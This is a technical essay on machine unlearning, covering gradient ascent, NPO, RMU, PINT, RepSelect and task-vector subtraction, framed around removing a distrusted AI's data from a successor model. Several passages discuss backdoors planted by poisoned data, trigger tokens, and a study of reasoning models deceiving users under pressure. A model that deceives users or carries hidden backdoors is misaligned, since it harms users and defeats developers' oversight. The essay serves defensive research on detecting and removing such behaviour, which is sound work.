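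*MUSE* (2024) is a benchmark that uses more realistic text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. On questions about the deleted news, SimNPO scored 45 and a retrained model 33, so SimNPO removed too little. It removed too much of the deleted books, scoring zero compared with 29 for the retrained model. It also scored only 48 on the text it should have kept, compared with 75 for retraining. Without a retrained model, a developer couldn't have known whether SimNPO had removed too little or too much.

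A newer method adds a rule for stopping. In Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the software compares each token of a forgotten passage with the model's $k$ likeliest alternatives, and pushes it down only while its share of their combined probability is too high. If that share is at most $\rho$ for all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the passage's $T$ tokens, the probability that the model reproduces the whole passage is at most

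$$\rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}$$

The method took 88 seconds to remove 10% of the TOFU authors, compared with 542 for SimNPO, and preserved more utility. Its limit applies to the model's output and not just to the model's loss, unlike the limits on NPO and SimNPO. However, the limit covers only exact reproduction, which is a minor concern when the text is something like the distrusted AI's explanation of income tax. The same study found that SimNPO's forgetting can be fragile. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, raised the score for reciting the deleted books from 0 to 71.

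### The same data in a different order

Most of these methods do not account for when the model learned the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that this timing matters for methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, which it calls local methods.

Their proof concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. The model trains on dataset $A$ and then on dataset $B$, or the other way round. Each stage minimises

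$$\lVert X\theta - y \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the correct outputs and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ the weights from the previous stage. The second term keeps the weights near where that stage left them, so the two orders end at different weights, $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between them.

Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set, with inputs $X_U$, outputs $y_U$ and $k$ examples:

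$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top (X_U \theta_{t-1} - y_U)$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y_U$ and leaves

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top X_U$$

Every step therefore stretches the difference between the models along the directions of the forget examples and leaves the rest of it alone. The theorem turns this into a statement about predictions. Let $d_t$ be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs. After some initial number of steps,

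$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2 \lVert P\Delta_0 \rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

$P\Delta_0$ is the part of the original difference that lies along the forget examples, $\rho$ is an average of the stretching per step, and $\sigma$ measures how much the test predictions depend on those directions. All three are above zero, so the gap between the models' predictions grows exponentially. With $\rho = 0.1$, another 50 steps multiply the bound by about 14,000.

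If both unlearned models were within $\varepsilon$ of a retrained model, they would be within $4\varepsilon$ of each other. Once the lower bound on the distance between them exceeds $4\varepsilon$, unlearning must have failed for at least one of them, even though both were trained on the same data and unlearned in the same way.

The theorem is less convincing for a few steps than for many. It compares both models with a single retrained model, but a developer that repeated each run in its own order would get two retrained models, which might differ. The distance between those two is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models grows exponentially, so the conclusion still holds after many steps. The exponential growth comes from the squared loss, whose gradient increases with the error. A language model's loss behaves more like the one-number example, where each step adds a roughly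 constant amount.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested short unlearning runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, the TOFU authors, school maths and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They made four versions of each model by placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other datasets in the order listed. They then applied the same gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to every version, without a retain term. The table shows how far one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals.

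| Base model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The 13- and 14-billion-parameter models had a smaller step size. Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect, and it appears in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and method. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one pass of gradient ascent made the refusals more likely.

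Side effects also varied with the order. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Two versions of the same Llama model could begin with nearly identical predictions and still diverge, so a developer couldn't foresee the result by testing the model beforehand. The experiments didn't include a retrained model, so they don't show which order ends up closest to retraining.

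A smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues is more worrying for anyone trying to remove a trait. They taught a 3-billion-parameter model two ways of agreeing to each of 40 unsafe requests and one way of refusing, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the agreeing phrasings. In two of the orders, the other agreeing phrasing also became unlikely. In the other four it survived, so gradient ascent had removed one phrasing but not the behaviour of agreeing to unsafe requests.

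The paper excludes three kinds of method from its conclusions: those that use information from the retain set, those that prepare for unlearning during the original training, and certified procedures with stronger assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover gradient difference, or NPO and SimNPO in their usual form with a retain term. Yu and colleagues doubt that using retained text scales well, because the amount needed typically grows with the variety of the data. A developer also knows the order in which its model saw the training data, but the paper doesn't propose a method that uses this.

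### Unlearning from the forget set alone

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) later proved a similar limit without relying on training order. They study methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Their simplest example is a program that learns a threshold by returning the smallest number labelled "positive". Suppose the positive numbers are 3, 5 and 8 in one dataset and 3, 7 and 8 in another. Both give a threshold of 3. If someone deletes the 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, but the unlearning method has the same information in both cases and can't tell which answer is right.

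The general result covers $N$ datasets that produce the same model but need well-separated ones after the same deletion. Since the method must treat them all alike, it has to spread its output over $N$ targets, and its probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the method also leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, then roughly

$$\varepsilon \ge \log N$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a close relative of the one in certified unlearning. For a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the widest possible gap between two classes, no finite $\varepsilon$ works for every dataset, even when the request is to delete one example.

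A model could avoid the limit by storing more about its data than it needs for its predictions. With $n$ examples drawn from $K$ possible values, the threshold program ordinarily stores about $\log(K/n)$ bits. To support deletions of up to $m$ examples, it would need on the order of $m \log(K/n)$ bits, so the storage grows in proportion to the largest deletion it must support. In a ridge regression example, the fitted weights are zero whatever the data, yet unlearning would require storing information in proportion to the size of the dataset.

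These are very simple learners, and Radić and colleagues leave modern networks to future work. Large language models memorise a good deal of their training text, and it is an open question whether an unlearning method could use that. Forget-only methods can also succeed when the model and the forget set are enough to determine the retrained model. But a developer that still has its retain set has good reason to use it.

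### Larger forget sets and larger models

On TOFU, most methods get worse as the forget set grows. Zhang and colleagues found that several methods reached a forget quality above 0.05 when removing 1% of the authors. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed that threshold, and at 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the model's utility. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) also reports that at 5% and 10%, models unlearned with the standard methods gave mostly nonsense answers about deleted authors, unlike a retrained model.

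With the retain term, NPO still passed on much larger forget sets, at 20% and 30% of the data and, after some tuning, at 50% and 90%. This is only limited encouragement for a forget set that is a tenth of the data, because the weight on the retain term had to rise to 5 and then to 12. With that much weight, the model is mostly training again on the retained data, which is easy with 20 authors and much harder with 18 trillion tokens. The forget sets were also small, since even 90% of TOFU is only 3,600 short answers.

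*MUSE* includes a scaling test that repeats the unlearning with increasingly large forget sets and tracks how each score changes. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applied this test to its own method and noted that many earlier methods had scaled poorly to very large amounts of text. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found that a model unlearned with NPO forgot well in English but lost substantial utility as the forget set grew. They also translated TOFU and found that, with most methods, unlearning a fact in one language did not remove it in others. A distrusted AI's habits could likewise survive in other languages if the developer unlearned only its English text.

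Model size seems to matter less. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on TOFU. Before unlearning, larger models reproduced the answers more accurately. Their scores scaled as model size to the power 0.27 on the original questions and 0.11 on reworded ones. After unlearning with SimNPO or the newer method, models of every size retained about equally little about the deleted authors, and the larger ones kept more utility. The invented model has almost 30 times as many active parameters as the largest of these, so the trend is only weak evidence of how it would behave. The models had also learned the deleted facts in one short stage just before unlearning, and those facts concerned people who appear nowhere else.

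### Two trillion tokens of ordinary text

In Case B, one pass of gradient ascent over the forget set costs as much as training on it did, about $6 million or a tenth of the original run. Adding a retain term with an equal amount of text doubles the cost. NPO also requires running the original model once over the forget set, which adds about $2 million. These methods are much cheaper than retraining, at $55 million, only if one or two passes are enough. Zhang and colleagues used ten passes on TOFU. Ten passes over two trillion tokens would cost as much as the original run, before counting any retained text. In Case A, gradient ascent is not worth using even for one pass, because repeating the fine-tuning from the clean checkpoint costs about $1 million.

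Damage to the model's general language ability would probably be a bigger obstacle than the compute required. Pretraining stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the gradients of the forget and retain sets probably still share a direction in which further training would improve that ability. Gradient ascent on correct, fluent explanations of tax law and Python moves the model backwards along this direction.

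Zhang and colleagues tested a small artificial version of this problem. They trained a simple classifier on a forget set and a retain set that had different labels but inputs from the same distribution. An unlearned model therefore could not depart from the retrained model on the forget set without departing from it equally on the retain set. NPO with a retain term came closest to retraining.

Results on real text are similar. When Jha and colleagues skipped the search for documents and gave SimNPO the exact passages to suppress, the six models could reproduce 99% fewer passages from the chosen songs and books. They could also reproduce 86% fewer passages from the songs and books they were meant to keep, and lost 16 points on average on a test of reasoning. These side effects may be worse when removing a distrusted AI's training data, because text such as an explanation of income tax has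 less distinctive wording than a song.

The losses also have the wrong target. A retrained model would probably predict the distrusted AI's text only slightly worse than the original model does, but NPO and SimNPO reach their minimum when the text has zero probability, and neither formula includes the probability a retrained model would assign. Suppose retraining would raise the loss by 0.01 per token. A 1,000-token document would then be about 22,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ would be 0.54 at that point, so NPO would still be lowering the text's probability at about half strength when it should have stopped. A developer could choose $\beta$ and the number of steps to avoid this, but would need the retrained model in order to know what probability to target.

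A matched retain set might help more than a random one. If the developer pairs each of the AI's documents with someone else's on the same subject, the gradients for what they share, such as tax law and good grammar, should largely cancel, leaving mainly what distinguishes one author from the other. Rephrased web pages can be paired with their originals. This is the most promising form of gradient difference for diffuse data, but none of these studies tried it at anything like this scale, and the loss would still be unbounded below.

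### Whether a small sample would do

The developer may not need to process all two trillion tokens, because gradient ascent follows an average gradient, which a few batches can estimate well. A sample of 2 billion tokens, a thousandth of the forget set, would cost about $6,000 per pass. Jha and colleagues cite several studies in which the choice of a small part of the forget set greatly changed the balance between forgetting and damage. Di Gennaro and colleagues' stopping rule monitors only 8 to 16 forget examples.

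Unlearning only a sample of the data works when the sample contains whatever the developer wants to remove. If an AI begins every refusal with the same apology, a few hundred refusals will show it as well as a million, and suppressing it in some should suppress it in the rest. This doesn't work for separate facts, because unlearning facts about one invented author doesn't make the model forget another. Unlearning a sample therefore can't achieve retrain equivalence when each document taught the model something different.

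Traits fall somewhere in between. Any sample of the AI's writing will contain a habit that runs through all of it, but it will also contain good grammar and correct tax law, which are likely to make up far more of the average gradient. The paraphrases that survived in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and the facts that survived in other languages, also show that forgetting often doesn't extend far beyond the examples used. A developer that has identified a trait could still try many samples and settings with little compute and test the model after each. If nobody has noticed the trait, the developer has no such test and can't tell whether another thousand steps would remove the trait or only make the model worse at everything else.

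## Corrupting the model's internal representations

Gradient ascent and its successors change the probabilities that a model gives to the words in the forget set. Another family of approximate methods changes the model's activations, the numbers from which it computes those probabilities. Each layer represents every token as a list of activations and passes the list to the next layer. If a passage's activations contain no usable information, the later layers can't produce a sensible answer from them.

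### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The developer picks one layer, fairly early in the network, and draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays the same throughout. Let $h(t)$ be the current model's activations at that layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the original model's. On text from the forget set, RMU minimises the average of

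$$\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

which moves every token's activations towards the same point, at a distance $c$ from zero. On retained text it minimises the average of

$$\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

which keeps the activations where they were. The total loss is the first average plus $\alpha$ times the second. Only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it change, and training takes between 150 and 500 updates.

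Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget loss into two parts. If $\bar h$ is the average of the activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$ over $m$ tokens, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert h_i - c\,u \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2$$

The first part moves the average to the target. The second pulls the tokens' activations together, so that later layers can no longer distinguish the tokens.

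The direction of $u$ seems to matter less than the size of $c$. Li and colleagues first steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. They switched to a random direction after finding that the effect came from making the activations larger.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. They test knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon, but leave out the most sensitive details. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of biology and computer security, then checked for damage to general knowledge with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on all of these tests.

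| Model | Layer | $c$ | $\alpha$ | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three older methods tested on Zephyr all removed less knowledge than RMU and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. RMU's average loss was small, but it caused large losses on neighbouring subjects. Yi-34B fell from 57% to 22% on ordinary virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security, while college biology lost only five points. A later research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, concluded that RMU largely works by adding a large random signal inside the model in hazardous contexts, and that much of the knowledge remains.

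RMU also works less well on some newer models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combined forgetting and general knowledge into one score and found that RMU barely changed it on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their version of RMU, which compares only the directions of activations and adjusts $\alpha$ during training, did better on three of four models. On Llama 3.1 it scored zero, meaning that general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

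Shkabrii and colleagues had more success with a method called PINT. Instead of sending all activations to one point, PINT makes the final layer's activations statistically independent of the token that comes next. For a batch with $m$ token positions, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ records how similar each pair of activations is, $L$ records which pairs have the same next token, and $H$ subtracts the averages. In the limit, this quantity is zero only if the activations reveal nothing about the next token. Its square root, times a factor that depends on the model, also limits how many tokens of the forget set the model can predict correctly beyond chance. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, PINT lowered the hazardous computing score from 53.0% to 27.6%, and MMLU by only 0.2 points.

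PINT is also more precise than RMU. In one test, a model learned the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people and then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them. Both methods removed the occupations, but accuracy on the university subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and stayed at 97% with PINT.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) explain why such damage is common. In a Llama model, they found that the 50 directions in which activations varied most on hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation on retained text. Those directions represented common words and broad ideas such as "virus", while weaker ones represented the niche facts. RepSelect therefore scales down the strongest 512 directions before it updates the weights. They limited every method to the same small change in predictions on ordinary text, then tried to teach the unwanted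 material back before measuring the results. RepSelect reduced the probability of unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, including RMU.

### A subject the model can recognise

RMU has to scramble some inputs and leave others alone, so the model must be able to tell them apart. A short calculation shows how different they have to be. Let $x$ be a token together with the text before it, and let $p_S(x)$ and $p_R(x)$ be its frequencies in the forget and retain sets. If the model could set its activations freely for every input, the total loss would be lowest at

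$$h(x) = h_0(x) + w(x)\,\big(c\,u - h_0(x)\big), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_S(x) + \alpha\,p_R(x)}$$

The weight $w(x)$ is the fraction of the distance that the activations move towards the random target. With $\alpha = 1{,}200$, the activations for an input equally common in the forget and retain sets move less than 0.1% of the way. They move halfway when the input is 1,200 times as common in the forget set as in the retain set.

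Papers on rebuilding viruses easily meet that condition when the retain set is a collection of Wikipedia articles, as it was for Li and colleagues. They had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them. This fits the formula, because a retain set closer to the forget set raises $p_R(x)$ for the inputs the developer wants to scramble.

In Case B, an explanation of income tax is about as common in the distrusted AI's text as in everyone else's. A large $\alpha$ would leave its activations almost unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the activations for both authors' explanations would move halfway to the random target, and so would those for algebra and cookery. No value of $\alpha$ scrambles one author's text without scrambling the other's unless something in the text shows who wrote it.

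### Style, subjects and traits

Style could reveal the author of a long document. Suppose each token adds 0.01, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio between $p_S(x)$ and $p_R(x)$. After about 710 tokens the ratio would reach 1,200, and a model that could add up this evidence would start to scramble the text. But RMU acts on an early layer, which may not be able to add it up.

Even if the method did scramble the model's representations of the AI's text, it would create new problems. A model trained on two trillion of the AI's tokens probably writes somewhat like it, so the model's own long answers might trigger the scrambling partway through. Whatever the AI taught would also remain available in any other style. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question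 could make models unlearned this way misbehave, and compared such tokens to backdoor triggers. Many of these tokens would be technical terms in the biology tests, but nearly all of them are everyday words in the distrusted AI's text.

If the developer targets the AI's subjects instead, RMU would damage nearly everything the model can do, because the AI wrote about nearly everything. Even one subject is hard to remove without damaging related ones. When Li and colleagues made Zephyr forget international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71% to 37%. PINT's more precise objective doesn't solve this problem. At full strength, it would leave the model predicting the AI's explanation of income tax no better than by guessing common words, whereas a retrained model would predict most of it.

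A trait is a better target in principle, but it appears in the model's behavior rather than in the subject of the question. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers usually turn abstract requests, such as removing a trait, into a set of sample texts, so the developer must again have identified the trait first. Results are mixed even when the developer has done so.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tested unlearning methods on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that, when instructed to please the user, often agreed with the user's false belief despite having the right answer. One representation method, SSPU, lowered the deception rate from 50% to 29% in the first model but raised it from 72% to 87% in the second. Another, R²MU, made both models incoherent on these questions. Tang and Khanna point out that such methods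 give the model no target answer. Their own method, which trains the model on its honest answers, each with a short note acknowledging the pressure, reduced deception to 2.5% and 1.0%.

Atil and colleagues found similar results for toxic language, which an objective like RMU's reduced by only 2–3%. They reduced toxicity by 6–24% by finding a separate direction for it in each of nine layers and training the model's activations on toxic text to be perpendicular to that layer's direction. The directions differed a good deal between layers, so an intervention at one layer would miss much of the trait.

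The choice of target vector can also give the model a new trait. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truth, and the unlearned models became more truthful. This side effect was welcome, but a developer should test whatever vector it uses.

RepSelect comes closest to what removing diffuse data would require, because it is designed to leave intact whatever the forget set shares with ordinary text. Sondej and colleagues tested it on flattery and on answers that condone cruelty to animals, pairing each bad example with a harmless one that had the same prompt or context. Ten examples of condoning cruelty produced more than half of the full effect. However, the method first trains a temporary adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Without this step, the effect was between 14% and 66% smaller on the two tendencies and on a set of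 facts about real people.

A developer could try RepSelect on the distrusted AI's documents, paired with documents by other writers on the same subjects, without first naming a trait to remove. But a habit that ran through all of the AI's text might be one of the strongest directions, and the tested version would then protect it. The version the researchers now recommend finds the strong directions in the retain set, which should avoid this problem. The largest forget set they used had 894 short texts, so how RepSelect would behave on trillions of tokens is unknown.

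### Poisoned data

Some experiments try to remove tampered data, which is closer to removing a distrusted AI's data than removing knowledge of a subject is. Shkabrii and colleagues used a model with 2.7 billion parameters whose training had included random noise. After unlearning, they used a statistical test to check whether the model's gradients still showed traces of the noise. The unlearning method PINT made the noise undetectable by this test while keeping 91% of the model's utility on clean text, compared with 63% for the best of six other methods, including RMU.

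This result is encouraging for diffuse data because the noise had no topic. But 91% here means that perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, rose by about 10% on text that should have been unaffected, which is a large loss for a frontier model. The researchers also knew exactly which examples contained the noise, and noise is much easier to tell from ordinary text than one author's prose is from another's.

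Other work is less encouraging. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which leading unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. In *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for image classifiers, three unlearning methods handled deliberately mislabelled pictures well but failed to disable a backdoor, so success against one kind of poison is weak evidence of success against another.

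*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining fails if the list of poisoned data is incomplete. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* mentions that poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model that matches images with text. If the same share worked in the invented model, 2 billion tokens would be enough, which is a thousandth of what the distrusted AI wrote. A search that found 99.9% of the AI's output might therefore still leave the backdoor in place. When the list is incomplete, a method that generalises from known examples could in principle do better than retraining. Schoepf and Foster's method, which weakens the weights that matter most to the known poison, lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it was based on.

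### Suppressing one narrow capability

Representation methods are very cheap. Running 500 RMU updates with 25 million tokens in each, a generous amount, would cost the invented developer under $40,000 at the earlier prices, compared with $55 million for retraining. A RepSelect run took 5 to 20 minutes on models of up to 16 billion parameters.

RMU also doesn't need every document on the subject. Li and colleagues never trained on the test questions, and RMU's effect carried over to 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before deploying a model. They therefore didn't count on it to withstand fine-tuning by outsiders, which restores the knowledge. They also suggest giving approved users, such as virologists, the original model.

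PINT or RMU could help a developer who discovers something specific, for instance that the distrusted AI taught the successor how to attack a particular kind of industrial equipment. Either method could suppress that knowledge within days while the developer prepared a clean training run. The model would also lose what it had learned about the subject from other sources, and it would keep everything else the distrusted AI had taught it.

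## Subtracting a task vector

A developer can also edit the weights directly. Kuo and colleagues built their model as a sum of separately trained parts, so they could delete a contributor's data exactly by subtracting its task vector. Ordinary training doesn't produce a model with separate parts, but a developer can still estimate a vector for the unwanted data and subtract it from the finished model.

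Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this negation. The developer fine-tunes a model with weights $\theta_0$ on the unwanted data, which gives new weights $\theta_1$. The task vector $\tau$ is the difference, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the weights $\theta$ of the model it wants to edit:

$$\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

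The developer chooses the scaling factor $\lambda$ by testing several values. In the original method, $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are the same, so the developer trains a copy of the model to do the unwanted task better and then moves the model's own weights in the opposite direction.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which has a floor, so the task vector can't grow forever, as the weight change can under gradient ascent. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task vector method converges. It also warns that damage to the rest of the model accumulates when a developer repeats the procedure for successive requests.

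### An example with two weights

In a toy example, a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero. It answers the forget set's question with $a$, and the right answer is 3. It answers the retain set's question with $b$, and the right answer is 2. Training on both sets gives the weights (3, 2). Training the starting model on the forget set alone gives (3, 0), which is also the task vector. Subtracting it from the finished model leaves (0, 2), the same weights as retraining on the retain set alone.

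Now suppose the model answers the retain question with $a + b$, and the right answer is 4. The model learns the forget set first and reaches (3, 0). Its answer to the retain question is then too low by 1, and gradient descent corrects this by raising both weights equally, to (3.5, 0.5). The task vector is still (3, 0), but subtracting it leaves (0.5, 0.5), and the model now answers 1 instead of 4, because the later training had built on what the forget set taught. Retraining on the retain set alone would have given (2, 2). Subtracting a multiple of the task vector cannot produce these weights, because it never changes the second weight.

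The vector's starting point also matters. If the developer had fine-tuned the finished model in the first case, nothing would have changed, because that model already answers the forget question correctly. In the second case, fine-tuning would have lowered $a$ from 3.5 to 3, and subtracting that change would have raised $a$ to 4, further from the retrained model.

### The toxicity experiment

Ilharco's group tested negation on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and had a classifier rate the toxicity of a thousand outputs from the edited model. They also measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) to check its general ability.

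| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. New examples of toxicity were enough, so nobody had to find the documents that taught GPT-2 to be toxic. The experiment therefore suppressed a known trait, with no attempt to undo the effect of particular training data.

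The result has not held up well on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The toxic vector shared a component with the vectors of unrelated tasks. When the researchers first removed what it shared with the vectors of seven other fine-tuned models, including some trained on physics books or Roman novels, subtraction reduced toxicity and preserved the other abilities. Lizzo and Heck describe an earlier method, Ethos, that is also meant to separate a vector's harmful components from general knowledge.

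A test on personas is closer to removing one AI's manner of writing. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to play 15 roles and then subtracted a vector for two of them. The models still played those two roles almost as before and became worse at the other 13.

### When weight changes add up

Ilharco's group noticed that the vectors for different tasks usually lie almost at right angles to each other, with the largest overlaps between similar tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. They suggested that this is why the vectors interfere so little. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) gave a more precise condition, weight disentanglement. Suppose each task $t$ has its own domain of inputs and its own vector $\tau_t$, and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output for input $x$. As *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*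 (2026) states it, the condition is that for any scaling factors $\alpha_t$ and any input from task $i$'s domain,

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = f(x;\,\theta_0 + \alpha_i\tau_i)$$

On inputs outside every domain, the model must answer as it did with its starting weights. Each vector then affects only its own domain, and a developer can remove one without changing the effects of the others.

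The condition makes sense only if the domains are separate. Suppose that an input $x$, such as a question about income tax, belongs to both the distrusted AI's domain and everyone else's. The equation must then hold for both domains, so $f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1)$ must equal $f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_2\tau_2)$ for any $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_2$ to zero shows that both must equal $f(x;\theta_0)$, so the vectors can be disentangled on a shared input only if neither changed the model's answer to it.

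Even when the domains are separate, the condition holds only approximately, and only near the starting weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested an image model and found small errors only in a small region around those weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives this as the reason task arithmetic works better after fine-tuning with a low learning rate and few steps.

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that subtraction works in a one-layer transformer when the two tasks are unrelated or contradict each other. If the tasks are very similar, no scaling factor makes the model fail at one while still performing the other well. They illustrated this with models that classify coloured digits as odd or even, where colour correlates with the answer. The table shows the best result for each pair of tasks when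 they added the first task's vector to a pretrained model and subtracted a multiple of the second's.

| Relation between the tasks | Best multiple to subtract | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Similar | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

In the last row, the best choice was to subtract nothing. The model scored 90.5% on a task whose vector it never received, because it had learned nearly the same thing from the similar task. That result is correct by the retraining standard, and any subtraction would have made the model worse than a retrained one.

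They also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The subtraction barely separated two books by the same author. Separating the distrusted AI's explanations from everyone else's would probably be harder, because they cover the same subjects and often use the same sentences.

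Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, start from the fact that joint training is not additive. Instead of fine-tuning on the forget set, they work out which part of the total weight change acts on the forget set's activations, and subtract that. For each direction in those activations, let $\sigma$ measure the overlap with the retain set, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. The solution keeps a fraction

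$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma + \mu\sigma^2}$$

of the weight change along that direction, where $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are settings that limit the damage. The developer then subtracts a multiple of what is left. With a large $\mu$, the method removes what belongs to the forget set alone and mostly leaves shared directions as they are.

This worked well for removing whole categories from image classifiers. When Tang and colleagues removed groups of five categories from a pretrained network, the best version of Unmerge scored 79.3% on the remaining test images, compared with 80.5% for retraining and 72.8% for ordinary negation. Unmerge did almost nothing when the forget set was a random selection of images. Such images share no distinct concept, and none of the other methods they tried on them reproduced retraining either. They can compute a score that predicts this failure before any editing. Of these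 tests, the one with random images is closest to Case B, though a distrusted AI's text would have some common style.

### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

In June 2025, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues proposed Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which computes the vector from a checkpoint saved before training on the unwanted data. Their paper, *Revisiting the Past*, argues that fine-tuning the finished model gives a poor estimate because that model has already learned the data. The two-weight example shows an extreme version of this problem.

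MSA fine-tunes the old checkpoint $\theta_0$ on the forget set to get a forget vector $\tau_f$. If retained data are available, it also fine-tunes on a sample of them, usually as large as the forget set, to get a retain vector $\tau_r$. It then applies both to the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\tau_f + \beta\tau_r$$

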